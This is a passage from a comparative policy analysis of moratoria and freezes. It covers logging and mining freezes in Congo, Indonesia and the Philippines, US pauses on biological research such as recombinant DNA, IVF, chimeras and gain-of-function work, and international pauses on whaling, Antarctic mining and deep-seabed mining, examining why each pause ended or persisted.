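Congress failed to pass the law during almost nine years of the freeze, then passed it about four years after the freeze ended. The freeze may have made the law less urgent, since there was no revenue from new mines to divide. One case cannot establish this explanation, but it does count against the idea that a freeze forces legislators to act.

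The EU's pause on GM crops also depended on new legislation, and legislators adopted the labelling and traceability rules in a little over four years. Their task was narrower than dividing up mining revenue, and trading partners were pressuring them.

A condition set by executive order is easier to drop than one set by statute, but that makes it a weaker guarantee that the rules will be ready first. Aquino imposed the bar by executive order, so a later president could lift it the same way. California's legislature put its condition on nuclear waste into a statute, which a governor cannot remove alone.

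The Philippine freeze lapsed before the country passed the required law. The result would count as a workable regime only if companies opened mines under new agreements. Leones expected this to take two to five years, while La Viña thought it could take ten or more where local people objected.

### Congo's 24-year freeze

The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has the world's second-largest tropical rainforest, stopped granting new industrial logging concessions in 2002. A presidential decree in 2005 set conditions for starting again. Under an agreement with donors for 2021–2031, quoted by the campaign group Rainforest Foundation UK (2026), the government may lift the freeze only after it has consulted people and drawn up a plan of where future concessions would go. The donors promised to pay for the plan by the end of 2022.

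An audit by the government's own financial inspectorate, published in 2022, found that ministers had granted new concessions in breach of the freeze. The campaign group Global Witness used the heading "The moratorium that wasn't" for its account of the freeze in an article on Congo's forest reforms.

The government has also tried several times to end the freeze. Environment ministers announced plans to lift it after the 2015 Paris climate agreement and again when it was 16 years old, according to two Global Witness statements. In July 2021 the cabinet approved lifting it, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African Union Urged to Address the Threat of Congo Forest Logging*. The minister wanted to review all existing logging contracts at the same time. More than two dozen scientists urged donors to consider suspending their funding if she lifted the freeze, according to Reuters reporter Ross,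 and it stayed in place.

Campaigners learned in mid-2026 that the government was preparing a law to lift the freeze. By then the forestry department had a map of proposed logging zones, but more than 70 organisations argued that the legal conditions had still not been met, according to EFE's *Greenpeace alerta de un proyecto de ley que abriría la selva*. Rainforest Foundation UK's *DRC Environment Minister commits to uphold logging moratorium* (2026) reports that the environment minister, Marie Nyange Ndambo, said on television on 7 July that the freeze would stay.

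Three days later, 24 years after the freeze began, the cabinet approved Congo's first national forest policy. It promises to require communities' consent to decisions about how forest is allocated and to give the public access to information about concessions. The government planned to send parliament an amendment to the 2002 Forest Code in September, according to *DRC Adopts First National Forest Policy with New Protections for Community Rights* (Chatterton, 2026). Campaigners fear that parts of the amendment could weaken the promises on consent.

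### Why there was little pressure to finish

Companies with existing concessions had little reason to demand new rules. The Philippines had issued 309 production-sharing agreements by 2021. Holders of these agreements could keep mining during the freeze, and the law that would have ended it was likely to raise their taxes. Their trade association opposed extending royalties to more mines. Companies without an agreement suffered. Yumul, Dimalanta and colleagues, some of whom worked for a mining exploration company, wrote that investment dried up.

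In Congo, companies do not even want all the existing concessions. Holders have turned many of them into conservation concessions, and more than half of the remaining logging concessions have stopped operating, according to a campaigner quoted by EFE. The secretary general of Indonesia's palm oil association said in 2021 that no company was trying to expand. Low demand, as well as protection from competitors, may explain why these freezes caused so little protest. All four let existing operators continue, so we cannot tell from them whether a freeze without that exemption would have ended sooner.

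Exemptions also give the government less reason to finish the licensing rules, because it tends to exempt the projects it wants most. Indonesia exempted rice and sugar from the start, and President Prabowo Subianto has since begun turning millions of hectares into food and biofuel plantations. The think tank Auriga Nusantara estimates that Indonesia lost 433,751 hectares of forest in 2025, 66% more than the year before, according to The Jakarta Post's *Next steps unclear after Indonesia’s pledge to stop clearing forests* (2026). Auriga links more than 78,000 of those hectares to the food and energy programmes. That is over half of the forest that Groom and colleagues estimate the freeze had saved by 2018, although the two estimates may use different definitions of forest and some of the cleared land may lie outside the area the freeze protects.

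In October 2026, Indonesian officials said the country no longer needed to clear forest for rice and would use degraded land for future food and biofuel crops. Over the next six weeks, 2,633 hectares of forest were cleared inside a sugar concession in South Papua, according to satellite analysis reported in The Straits Times' *Papua forest clearing tests Indonesia’s deforestation pledge*. It was still unclear whether the promise applied to existing concessions.

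Illegal activity has a similar effect, since a company that can get land without a permit does not need to lobby for a permit system. During the oil palm freeze, Indonesian officials found almost 3.4 million hectares of plantations in areas designated as forest. The 2020 law lets owners legalise such plantations if they meet certain requirements. Companies that obeyed the rules and waited got no comparable benefit, and other companies may expect the government to forgive illegal planting again.

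Widespread illegality is also an argument for keeping a freeze. In a briefing quoted in reddmonitor's *Coalition calls on the Democratic Republic of Congo not to lift*, the Congolese coalition warns that lifting the freeze could legitimise illegal practices that are already common. A ban on all new concessions is simpler to enforce than a licensing system, which needs inspectors who can check what each company does. If a government cannot enforce the licences it has already issued, finishing the rules for new ones may do little good.

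## Pauses on biological research

A biologist mainly needs a laboratory and funding to start work, whereas a logging company needs a concession. The US government has usually paused biological research by withholding its own funding, leaving privately funded work alone. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, has therefore acted much like a licensing agency, although a grant is not legally a licence.

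| Research | Start | Exit condition | End | Duration | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or containment | June 1976 | 1 year 11 months | Workable regime |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts | July 1976 | Review by residents | February 1977 | 7 months | Workable regime |
| In vitro fertilisation | September 1980 | Approval by an ethics board | June 1993 | 12 years 9 months | Lapse, then a funding ban on most embryo research |
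| Dangerous viruses, first pause | October 2014 | Risk assessment and new policy | December 2017 | 3 years 2 months | Workable regime, rarely used |
| Human-animal chimeras | September 2015 | New NIH policy | None | 11 years so far | Still frozen |
| Dangerous viruses, second pause | May 2025 | New policy, later also guidance and a review body | None | 19 months so far | Funding ban for the riskiest work, the rest still frozen |

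### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the new DNA as it multiplies. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

In July 1974, eleven prominent researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other used DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. The signers wanted this work to wait until someone had assessed the hazards better or found a way to keep the molecules from spreading. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

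No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have complied almost everywhere. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, and most of those depended on public money.

NIH created the committee in October 1974. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. A complete halt would not have shown how dangerous the experiments were, because nobody could measure the danger without doing them. The participants instead asked how securely a laboratory would have to contain each kind of experiment, given a cautious guess about its danger.

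NIH turned this idea into conditions for its grants on 23 June 1976. Its guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one suitable for lethal germs. They also set three levels of biological containment, based on how poorly the bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. The middle level required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to preserve the inserted DNA in the wild.

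Researchers could partly make up for a less secure laboratory by using weaker bacteria. Some work with primate DNA, for example, required either the most secure laboratory and moderately weakened bacteria, or the second most secure laboratory and the weakest bacteria. A few kinds of experiment remained prohibited.

This allowed the pause to end without agreement on how dangerous the research was. People who disagreed about an experiment could argue over whether it belonged one level higher or lower, which is easier to settle than whether to allow the whole field. Work that most people considered harmless could start right away, and the most worrying experiments could stay forbidden without delaying the others. Some permitted experiments still had to wait for a sufficiently weakened strain, which researchers at the University of Alabama took more than a year to develop.

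The levels also gave NIH a simple way to relax the rules as evidence came in. In 1977, specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. Two years later, researchers reported that DNA from a mouse virus was much less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest levels of containment, and NIH had replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review.

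Economic models of dangerous technologies support this kind of gradual opening. It worked here partly because the feared harm never appeared. If an early experiment had caused an outbreak, NIH could have raised the containment levels, but that might have come too late to stop the spread.

### Cambridge pauses again

On the day NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory with the second-highest level of physical containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, distrusted both Harvard and federal assurances. In July the council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop all work at the two highest levels for three months.

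The city appointed a review board of residents, none of whom did this kind of research. The board heard from scientists on both sides, and the council extended the pause until the board finished its review. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond those in the NIH guidelines. On 7 February the council passed an ordinance that largely followed this advice and prohibited experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

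The Cambridge ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including companies, but it did not drive the biotechnology industry away. Biogen, one of the industry's first companies, opened there in the early 1980s, and Cambridge is now one of its main centres. Companies may even have preferred a city that had already debated the issue and written its rules, though being close to two leading universities probably mattered more.

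The review board had an easier job than Asilomar's participants because it could start from a complete set of federal rules and decide what to add, as towns later did with cannabis shops. Still, the case shows that people without scientific training could work through a technical dispute in about half a year and allow most of the research.

### Objections to Asilomar

Scientists decided what the Asilomar meeting would cover and who would attend. They left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, and concentrated on laboratory accidents, which they knew how to reduce. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. Critics also objected that NIH was writing safety rules for research it funded and wanted to succeed.

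Supporters can reply that outsiders would probably have taken longer, and that nobody else had noticed the problem. This is a fair defence of the 1974 letter but a weaker defence of the rules, because the Cambridge residents reviewed those without much delay. NIH partly accepted the criticism, and from the end of 1978 its committee included more members from outside the field.

The guidelines were also weak because they bound only institutions that received federal money. Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have covered everyone, but none passed. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Britain, by contrast, required both public and private laboratories to notify the authorities of such work from 1978.

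The guidelines still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, as "a term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). The replacement that NIH proposed in August would keep that limit, but it would cover research with natural germs and toxins as well as genetically modified ones. NIH also wants to remove "red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026), so fifty years later it is still adjusting precautions to fit the risk.

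### A licence that nobody could issue

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body. In 1975 the US health department adopted a rule that it would not fund any proposal for IVF research until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. This amounted to a licensing system, with the board as the licensor.

The department did not convene the board until 1978. A proposal was already waiting from Pierre Soupart, a Vanderbilt University researcher who wanted to study whether IVF was safe for embryos. In May 1979 the board concluded that such research could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions, including a 14-day limit on how long an embryo could develop in the laboratory. The health secretary did not act on the report. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980, and Soupart died the next year without receiving his grant.

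The rule requiring the board's approval stayed in force after the board ceased to exist. The research was not banned, and researchers could still apply, but the lack of a board to approve their work created an unusual de facto pause.

Officials could have ended the pause by appointing new members. In 1988 the department announced that it would recreate the board and published a draft charter, but it never recreated the board. Embryo research had become part of the abortion dispute, and any appointment would have reopened that dispute. Leaving the board empty let successive administrations avoid the research without having to defend a ban.

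Congress removed the requirement in June 1993. NIH then asked an expert panel what it should fund, and the panel reported in 1994. In January 1996, before NIH had funded any of this work, Congress amended a spending law to bar federal money for creating embryos for research and for research that destroys embryos. The ban expires with each year's spending law, but Congress has always renewed it. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rules for researchers, states that NIH-funded scientists still may not derive stem cells from human embryos.

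Meanwhile, American clinics had developed IVF with private money and patients' fees. The country's first IVF baby was born in December 1981, a little over a year after the board lapsed, and by 1993 more than 200 clinics offered the treatment. The pause did little to prevent IVF, but it greatly reduced the publicly funded research done as the treatment spread. A cautious government would have wanted Soupart's question about safety answered before that happened.

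Britain had a similar argument over embryos but created a working licensing authority. An official inquiry recommended one in 1984, and a voluntary authority began work the next year, before Parliament legislated. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over in 1991. It has appointed members and gets most of its income from licence fees. It licenses clinics and embryo research, and applies the same 14-day limit to the research. An authority that can charge fees is harder to shut down through inaction than one that needs a new charter and budget from the department.

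### Human-animal chimeras

In September 2015 NIH announced that, while it considered its policy, it would not fund experiments that put human stem cells into very early animal embryos. The resulting animals, called chimeras, contain cells from both species. Researchers hope to one day grow human organs for transplants in pigs this way. The main worry is that human cells could end up in an animal's brain, eggs or sperm.

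NIH held a workshop that November and proposed new rules in August 2016. The rules would have lifted the pause, sent certain experiments to an internal committee for extra review and continued to deny funding for others. The public submitted thousands of comments. NIH does not appear to have adopted these rules or any others since, so the pause still seems to be in force after eleven years.

This pause did not end quickly, even though NIH controlled both the money and the rules. NIH needed no legislation and had a full draft within a year. But it had no deadline, and finishing the rules would have meant taking responsibility for experiments that many people find disturbing. Few scientists were affected, and some found private or foreign funding.

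NIH started another open-ended pause on a related subject in January 2026, according to Harvard Medical School. It stopped approving new human embryonic stem cell lines for funded research while it assesses alternatives. Researchers may continue to use lines already approved, so this pause, like many others, exempts incumbents.

### Dangerous viruses, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research makes germs or toxins more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. Its purpose is to help prevent outbreaks by predicting how viruses will evolve and preparing vaccines, but an accident could cause an outbreak.

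Flu researchers first paused some of this work themselves. In January 2012, after a public outcry over experiments with bird flu, they agreed to stop for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss the risks. They resumed a year later.

In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked privately funded researchers to pause such work voluntarily. NIH halted about 20 projects and later let roughly half of them continue.

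As part of the pause, a federal advisory board commissioned a long assessment of the risks and benefits and made its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance based on them in January 2017, and the health department took until December to turn that guidance into a procedure. NIH then lifted the pause and added an extra review for grants to make certain viruses more dangerous, as *The Verge* reported in *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Half of the 38-month pause therefore came after the board had made its recommendations.

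A panel of health department officials was responsible for the extra review. By 2021 it had considered three projects. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel considered only "a handful" in total and let nearly all of them go ahead unchanged.

The result was a workable regime by the test used here. However, the small number of approvals, which usually suggests that there is little activity, could also mean that risky work was going ahead without review. The panel saw only what the funding agencies sent it, and those agencies decided which of their own projects qualified. Critics say NIH-funded coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China, should have gone to the panel, while NIH has maintained that they did not meet the definition.

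A stricter policy adopted in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### The second pause

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, also called for agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. It gave the White House science office 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write the policy.

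NIH stopped considering new grants for such work within two days. In June it explained to researchers, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), how it would deal with existing grants, and in July it suspended 40 projects. According to Britschgi, hardly any of the 40 involved viruses, and several concerned bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed gain-of-function research, accused NIH staff of failing to report the virus projects they managed. That is one critic's explanation, but the list suggests that a pause can miss the work it was meant to stop when the people running a programme have to identify which parts of it to halt.

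The science office missed the September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. He said the disputes he saw were about how much the public would learn and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds. The suspension continued, so the researchers bore the burden of the delay.

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, after 441 days instead of 120. It bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven listed outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, if the research could seriously harm society. Agencies may fund research that could only potentially lead to one of those outcomes after an independent review body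 has checked that it stays outside the ban.

The second group is still waiting. The government promised to keep the suspension in place until agencies had issued guidance and the review body existed. It set a 90-day deadline for creating the body, which was 18 October 2026. The policy gives 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another, so that deadline either passed on 17 November 2026 or will fall on 16 January 2027.

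NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date and confirms that the projects it has flagged remain paused. Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for the guidance in its list, which runs to 16 November, and the review body does not appear to have started work. So in early December 2026, federal funding is banned for the most dangerous experiments and frozen for those that might qualify for approval.

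Scientists disagree about what the policy will mean in practice. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The problem is the boundary between the two groups, which depends on whether an outcome is a substantial risk or merely possible. Researchers could lose federal funding for up to five years if they misjudge it, so they may avoid any work close to the boundary.

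The American Society for Microbiology objects that broad definitions will hold back work on infectious diseases. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending more on safe facilities and training instead. This resembles NIH's 1976 approach, which let most experiments go ahead in suitably secure laboratories. The new policy also requires precautions, but it denies federal money to the forbidden group of experiments however secure the laboratory is.

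This difference is defensible. NIH could loosen the recombinant DNA rules because years of cautious work had produced reassuring evidence, but a single escape of a virus that could cause a pandemic might do most of its damage before anyone could respond.

The ban does not cover private research, which the 1976 guidelines also left out. The government acknowledges that stopping it would take legislation. But institutions that receive federal money must report any such work they do with other funds.

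### Who writes the rules and who decides

Having the power to write the rules did not ensure that an agency would end a pause. NIH has had that power over research on both recombinant DNA and chimeras. It finished the recombinant DNA rules in under two years but has not finished the chimera rules after eleven. The health department could have revived IVF funding at any time by appointing a board or changing its own rule, but Congress eventually did so instead.

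| Research | Who could write the rules | The body that was to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | NIH | Committee with members and NIH support, set up within three months |
| In vitro fertilisation | Health department or Congress | Board without members or a budget after 1980 |
| Chimeras | NIH | Proposed committee, apparently never set up |
| Dangerous viruses | White House and health department | Panel of officials from 2017, new review body due in 2026 |

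The research resumed with approval where a body existed to decide, and stayed paused where none did. Appointing a board is not enough on its own, because governments tend to appoint and fund boards when they want decisions, and the IVF board was missing partly because the government did not want a decision. Still, a vacancy makes a decision much easier to avoid, since nobody has to announce a refusal or give reasons that a court could examine.

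A board also needs cases to decide, and the 2017 panel had members but depended on funding agencies to refer projects. The U.S. government has tried to fix this for the new review body. Researchers will send it declarations about projects that might qualify, and it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project does not qualify. The body must name its members, publish a report each year and try to finish each review within 90 days. The policy lists more than a dozen kinds of expertise the body should have, from microbiology to law enforcement, but does not mention a budget.

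Researchers also differed in how hard they pushed for rules. In 1974 nearly everyone who could do recombinant DNA experiments relied on public grants, so the pause affected the whole field and its leaders wanted rules quickly. IVF doctors could earn a living from patients and needed a federal decision less. Under the bargaining models, a mild freeze should outlast a harsh one because the people it affects have less reason to push for its end, and a freeze on public funding becomes milder as private money grows.

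## Pauses that only an international agreement can end

Rules for taking whales from the high seas, minerals from Antarctica or metals from the deep ocean floor need the agreement of dozens of governments, because these places lie outside any country's generally recognised territory. NIH, by contrast, could finish its rules on chimeras without asking anyone outside the US government. A government that dislikes the internationally agreed rules can often leave the agreement or never join.

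| Pause | Start | Exit condition | End | Duration | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | 1985/86 season | New catch limits, after a review by 1990 | None | About 40 years so far | Still frozen |
| Antarctic minerals | October 1977 | Licensing treaty | October 1991 | 14 years | Prohibition |
| Deep seabed minerals | December 1969 | International regime, later mining rules | None | Almost 57 years so far | Still frozen |

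### Zero catch limits

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for the countries that have joined the 1946 whaling convention. In 1982 its members voted to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985/86 season and promised to review the effects "by 1990 at the latest" (International Environmental Agreements Database, *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*). According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, scientists had been too unsure about whale numbers to agree on limits, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

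Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes cast, under the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946). The 1982 decision to set the limits at zero passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted against it. The limits stay at zero until three quarters of voters agree to change them, so just over a quarter can keep the pause going indefinitely.

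Any government can join the International Whaling Commission, even one without whalers or a coast, and supporters and opponents of whaling have accused each other of recruiting allies. The commission now has 89 members. In 2006 the pro-whaling countries won a vote, 33 to 32, to declare the moratorium no longer necessary, but they would have needed 49 of those 65 votes to lift it.

### The formula and the missing inspectors

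The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a formula for safe catch limits. It uses past catches and repeated surveys of whale numbers, and gives lower limits when the surveys are less certain. If a stock seems to have fallen below 54% of its original size, the limit is zero.

The commission accepted a draft of the formula in 1992 and the final version in the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994). In the same resolution, it barred use of the formula until members also agreed on inspection and on ways to keep the total catch within the limits. Members had good reason to require this, because they had just learned that the Soviet Union had hidden large catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. Researchers later put the unreported total at almost 180,000 whales.

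Talks on inspection lasted twelve years. Delegates disagreed about how many international observers whaling ships should carry, how to track the ships, whether to check whale meat in shops against DNA records, and who should pay. In 2004 the chairman, Henrik Fischer, proposed a package that would have allowed whaling only in national waters for the first few years. Some governments thought its safeguards were too weak. Some also objected to linking the inspection rules to the end of the pause, so they could have agreed to the rules and still voted to keep catch limits at zero.

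Japan put its own version of the rules to a vote in 2005. It needed 39 votes but received 23, with 29 against and five abstentions. Members then voted to hold more meetings, but in 2006 the working group reported an impasse and formal work on the rules stopped.

The last serious attempt at a compromise was a draft decision in IWC (2010), which would have created a ten-year "interim period of stability" for settling the main disputes. It would have brought the remaining whaling under the commission's control and reduced catches, but members could not agree on it.

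### How Norway, Iceland and Japan got out

A government can escape a new catch limit by objecting to it within a few months. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the pause, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Norway and Russia have kept theirs, so the pause has never legally bound either country. Norway stopped commercial whaling for several years anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan, Norway Fret as Whaling Ban Holds* reported that in May 1993, hours after the commission had again kept the pause, Norway's foreign minister said Norway would announce a quota the following week. Norway sets its quotas with a version of the formula that the commission accepted but never used.

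Japan gave up its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then killed whales under an article of the convention that lets each government issue research permits for as many whales as it thinks fit, and sold the meat. In 2014, in a case brought by Australia, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Japan started another programme. In 2018 it lost a vote on resuming commercial whaling, and that December it announced that it would leave the convention.

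Japan has hunted whales commercially in its own waters since July 2019. It also promised to stop hunting in the Antarctic, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC*. The Australian Government's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018) called Japan's withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission extremely disappointing, although Australia had spent years trying to end the Antarctic hunt.

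Iceland had not objected to the pause in 1982. It left the commission in 1992 and later asked to rejoin with a reservation exempting it from the pause. Members rejected the reservation in 2001 by 19 votes to none, while 16 countries refused to take part in a vote they considered illegal, according to the IWC's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001). Members readmitted Iceland the following year. Nineteen governments then filed objections to the reservation, according to *International Convention for the regulation of whaling* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

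Iceland had promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that for as long as the inspection talks were making progress. The talks reached an impasse in mid-2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that October.

Iceland, Norway and Japan all still hunt whales. By mid-October 2026, Icelandic whalers had killed 80 fin whales that year, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). Norway has an annual quota of 1,400 minke whales but usually takes far fewer, and Japan authorised up to 412 whales for 2026. Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill next spring that could permanently end commercial whaling there, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

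The commission met in Hobart, Australia, in autumn 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that could have led to a return to commercial whaling, but it was no longer under consideration by the last day, as Alberts reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). The three-quarters rule can also block proposals from opponents of whaling. At the same meeting, a proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary fell four votes short.

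### Captured pause or conservation success

Japan and its allies see the moratorium as a scientific pause that opponents of whaling took over. The commission's scientists had never advised that conservation required halting all commercial whaling. When they later produced a formula for safe catch limits, the commission did not use it. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in 1993 because the commission had ignored the committee's unanimous advice. Australia, Britain and several other members oppose commercial whaling on principle, so better inspection rules would not have won their votes.

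Campaigners judge the pause by the number of whales alive. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, and the Animal Welfare Institute estimates that they killed tens of thousands a year before the pause. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, reports that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 between 1986 and August 2024, or a little over 1,100 a year. The group credits the pause with preventing the extinction of several species.

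The pause is probably only part of the reason. The commission had already protected blue and humpback whales in the 1960s, and catches were falling before 1982. Demand has also collapsed. People in Japan ate about 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s, according to WAMC, and eat roughly 5,000 now.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The pause could have helped whales but failed as a way to give governments time to write rules, because by 2004 governments had most of the rules and no longer agreed on what the rules were for.

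### Antarctica's licensing treaty

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set these claims aside without settling them and did not deal with mining. In October 1977 the consultative parties, the governments that run the continent's affairs under the treaty, urged everyone to refrain voluntarily from exploring for or extracting minerals while the parties worked towards agreed rules.

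They finished a licensing treaty in Wellington, New Zealand, in June 1988. A commission of member countries would have had to agree unanimously before opening any area to exploration. A smaller committee for that area, including the countries with claims there, would then have decided on individual permits. Nobody could have received a permit without enough information to judge the environmental effects.

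To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by 16 of the 20 consultative parties that had negotiated it, including every country with a territorial claim. In 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify it, arguing that Antarctica should be a protected wilderness. Two oil spills that year, one of them off the Antarctic Peninsula, had made mining harder to defend. Nineteen countries signed the treaty, but none ratified it.

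The United States, Britain and other supporters of licensing were now in a weak bargaining position, because without the treaty they had only a voluntary promise that had depended on progress towards a regime. In October 1991 the consultative parties adopted a protocol in Madrid that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. It has been in force since January 1998.

The ban on Antarctic mining has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. The consultative parties can change it at any time if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can also call a conference to review the protocol. Even then, the ban continues unless a binding regime is already in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Governments would therefore have to finish the licensing rules before anyone could mine, whereas the 1977 restraint was supposed to last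 only while they worked on the rules.

A change adopted at such a conference would need ratification by three quarters of the consultative parties, including all 26 that held that status in 1991. At the insistence of the United States, any country can leave the protocol on two years' notice if an agreed change has not taken effect within three years. The earliest a country could leave this way is therefore about 2053, and it could not do so if the conference had rejected every change.

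No member has left the protocol. This is only weak evidence that the ban would hold, because mining under thick ice or in Antarctic seas would be extremely expensive and no company has been ready to try. Russian ships have run seismic surveys that could help locate oil and gas. Russia describes the surveys as scientific research, which the protocol allows.

### Rules for the deep seabed

Lumps of rock called nodules cover parts of the Pacific floor and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that countries and companies must not exploit the deep seabed until an international regime existed. The resolution, which was not legally binding, passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States and other industrial countries voted against it.

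The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea established the international regime for seabed mining. Governments adopted the convention in 1982, and it created the International Seabed Authority when it took effect in 1994. The authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001 (Alberts and Alegría, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*), but it has not finished its rules for commercial mining. Its members have consistently held that mining must not start before they adopt those rules (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

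The authority's 36-member council can adopt the rules only by consensus. If the authority's expert commission recommends approving a mining application, the council needs a two-thirds majority, with further conditions, to reject it.

A clause agreed in 1994 offers a way around a deadlock over the rules. A country sponsoring a company that intends to apply for a mining licence can ask the council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application using the treaty and whatever rules exist.

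Nauru, a Pacific island country now called Naoero, invoked the clause in June 2021. It was sponsoring Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The two years ran out on 9 July 2023 without rules in place. Later that month the council set a new target of 2025, which it also missed.

Governments disagreed about whether the clause would force the council to approve a mine or only to consider one. They have not had to settle this, because no company has applied to the authority for a mining licence.

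Meanwhile, more countries began asking for a longer halt. Palau launched an alliance for a pause in 2022, and 46 countries supported a pause by July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). They want mining to wait until researchers have filled the main gaps in knowledge about deep-sea life. Palau does not oppose using marine resources in general, since it co-sponsored the whaling proposal in Hobart.

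This condition is harder to meet than finishing a set of regulations, and the delay may slow the research. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they had planned, and they blame the lack of mining rules. Their surveys are supposed to supply some of the seabed data that the cautious countries want.

The authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, had stressed the importance of finishing the rules by the end of 2026, according to Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*. At the July meeting, delegates made progress on test mining and on how much control a sponsoring country must have over its company. They had not agreed on how to put a price on environmental damage or how to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land. The council adopted no rules, but asked for a draft timetable, with written comments due by 31 December. It meets again in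 March 2027.

### The American route

The United States never joined the Law of the Sea convention. In 1980 Congress passed a law for licensing American companies to mine the international seabed, as an interim measure while other countries finished negotiating. The law banned commercial mining before 1988. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the law, issued four exploration licences in 1984, but low metal prices and immature technology kept companies from going further.

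In April 2025, President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up these licences. Within days, The Metals Company applied through a new American subsidiary. Since January 2026, a NOAA rule has allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The Metals Company's subsidiary applied for both the day after NOAA published the rule, for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor.

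At least six other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría found that the areas companies have applied for or received from the United States in the main nodule region are now about half as large as those the authority has designated there. Some of the areas overlap. The Metals Company wants an American permit for seabed that its subsidiaries already hold under contracts with the authority. Greenpeace argues that those contracts help the company by keeping rivals out.

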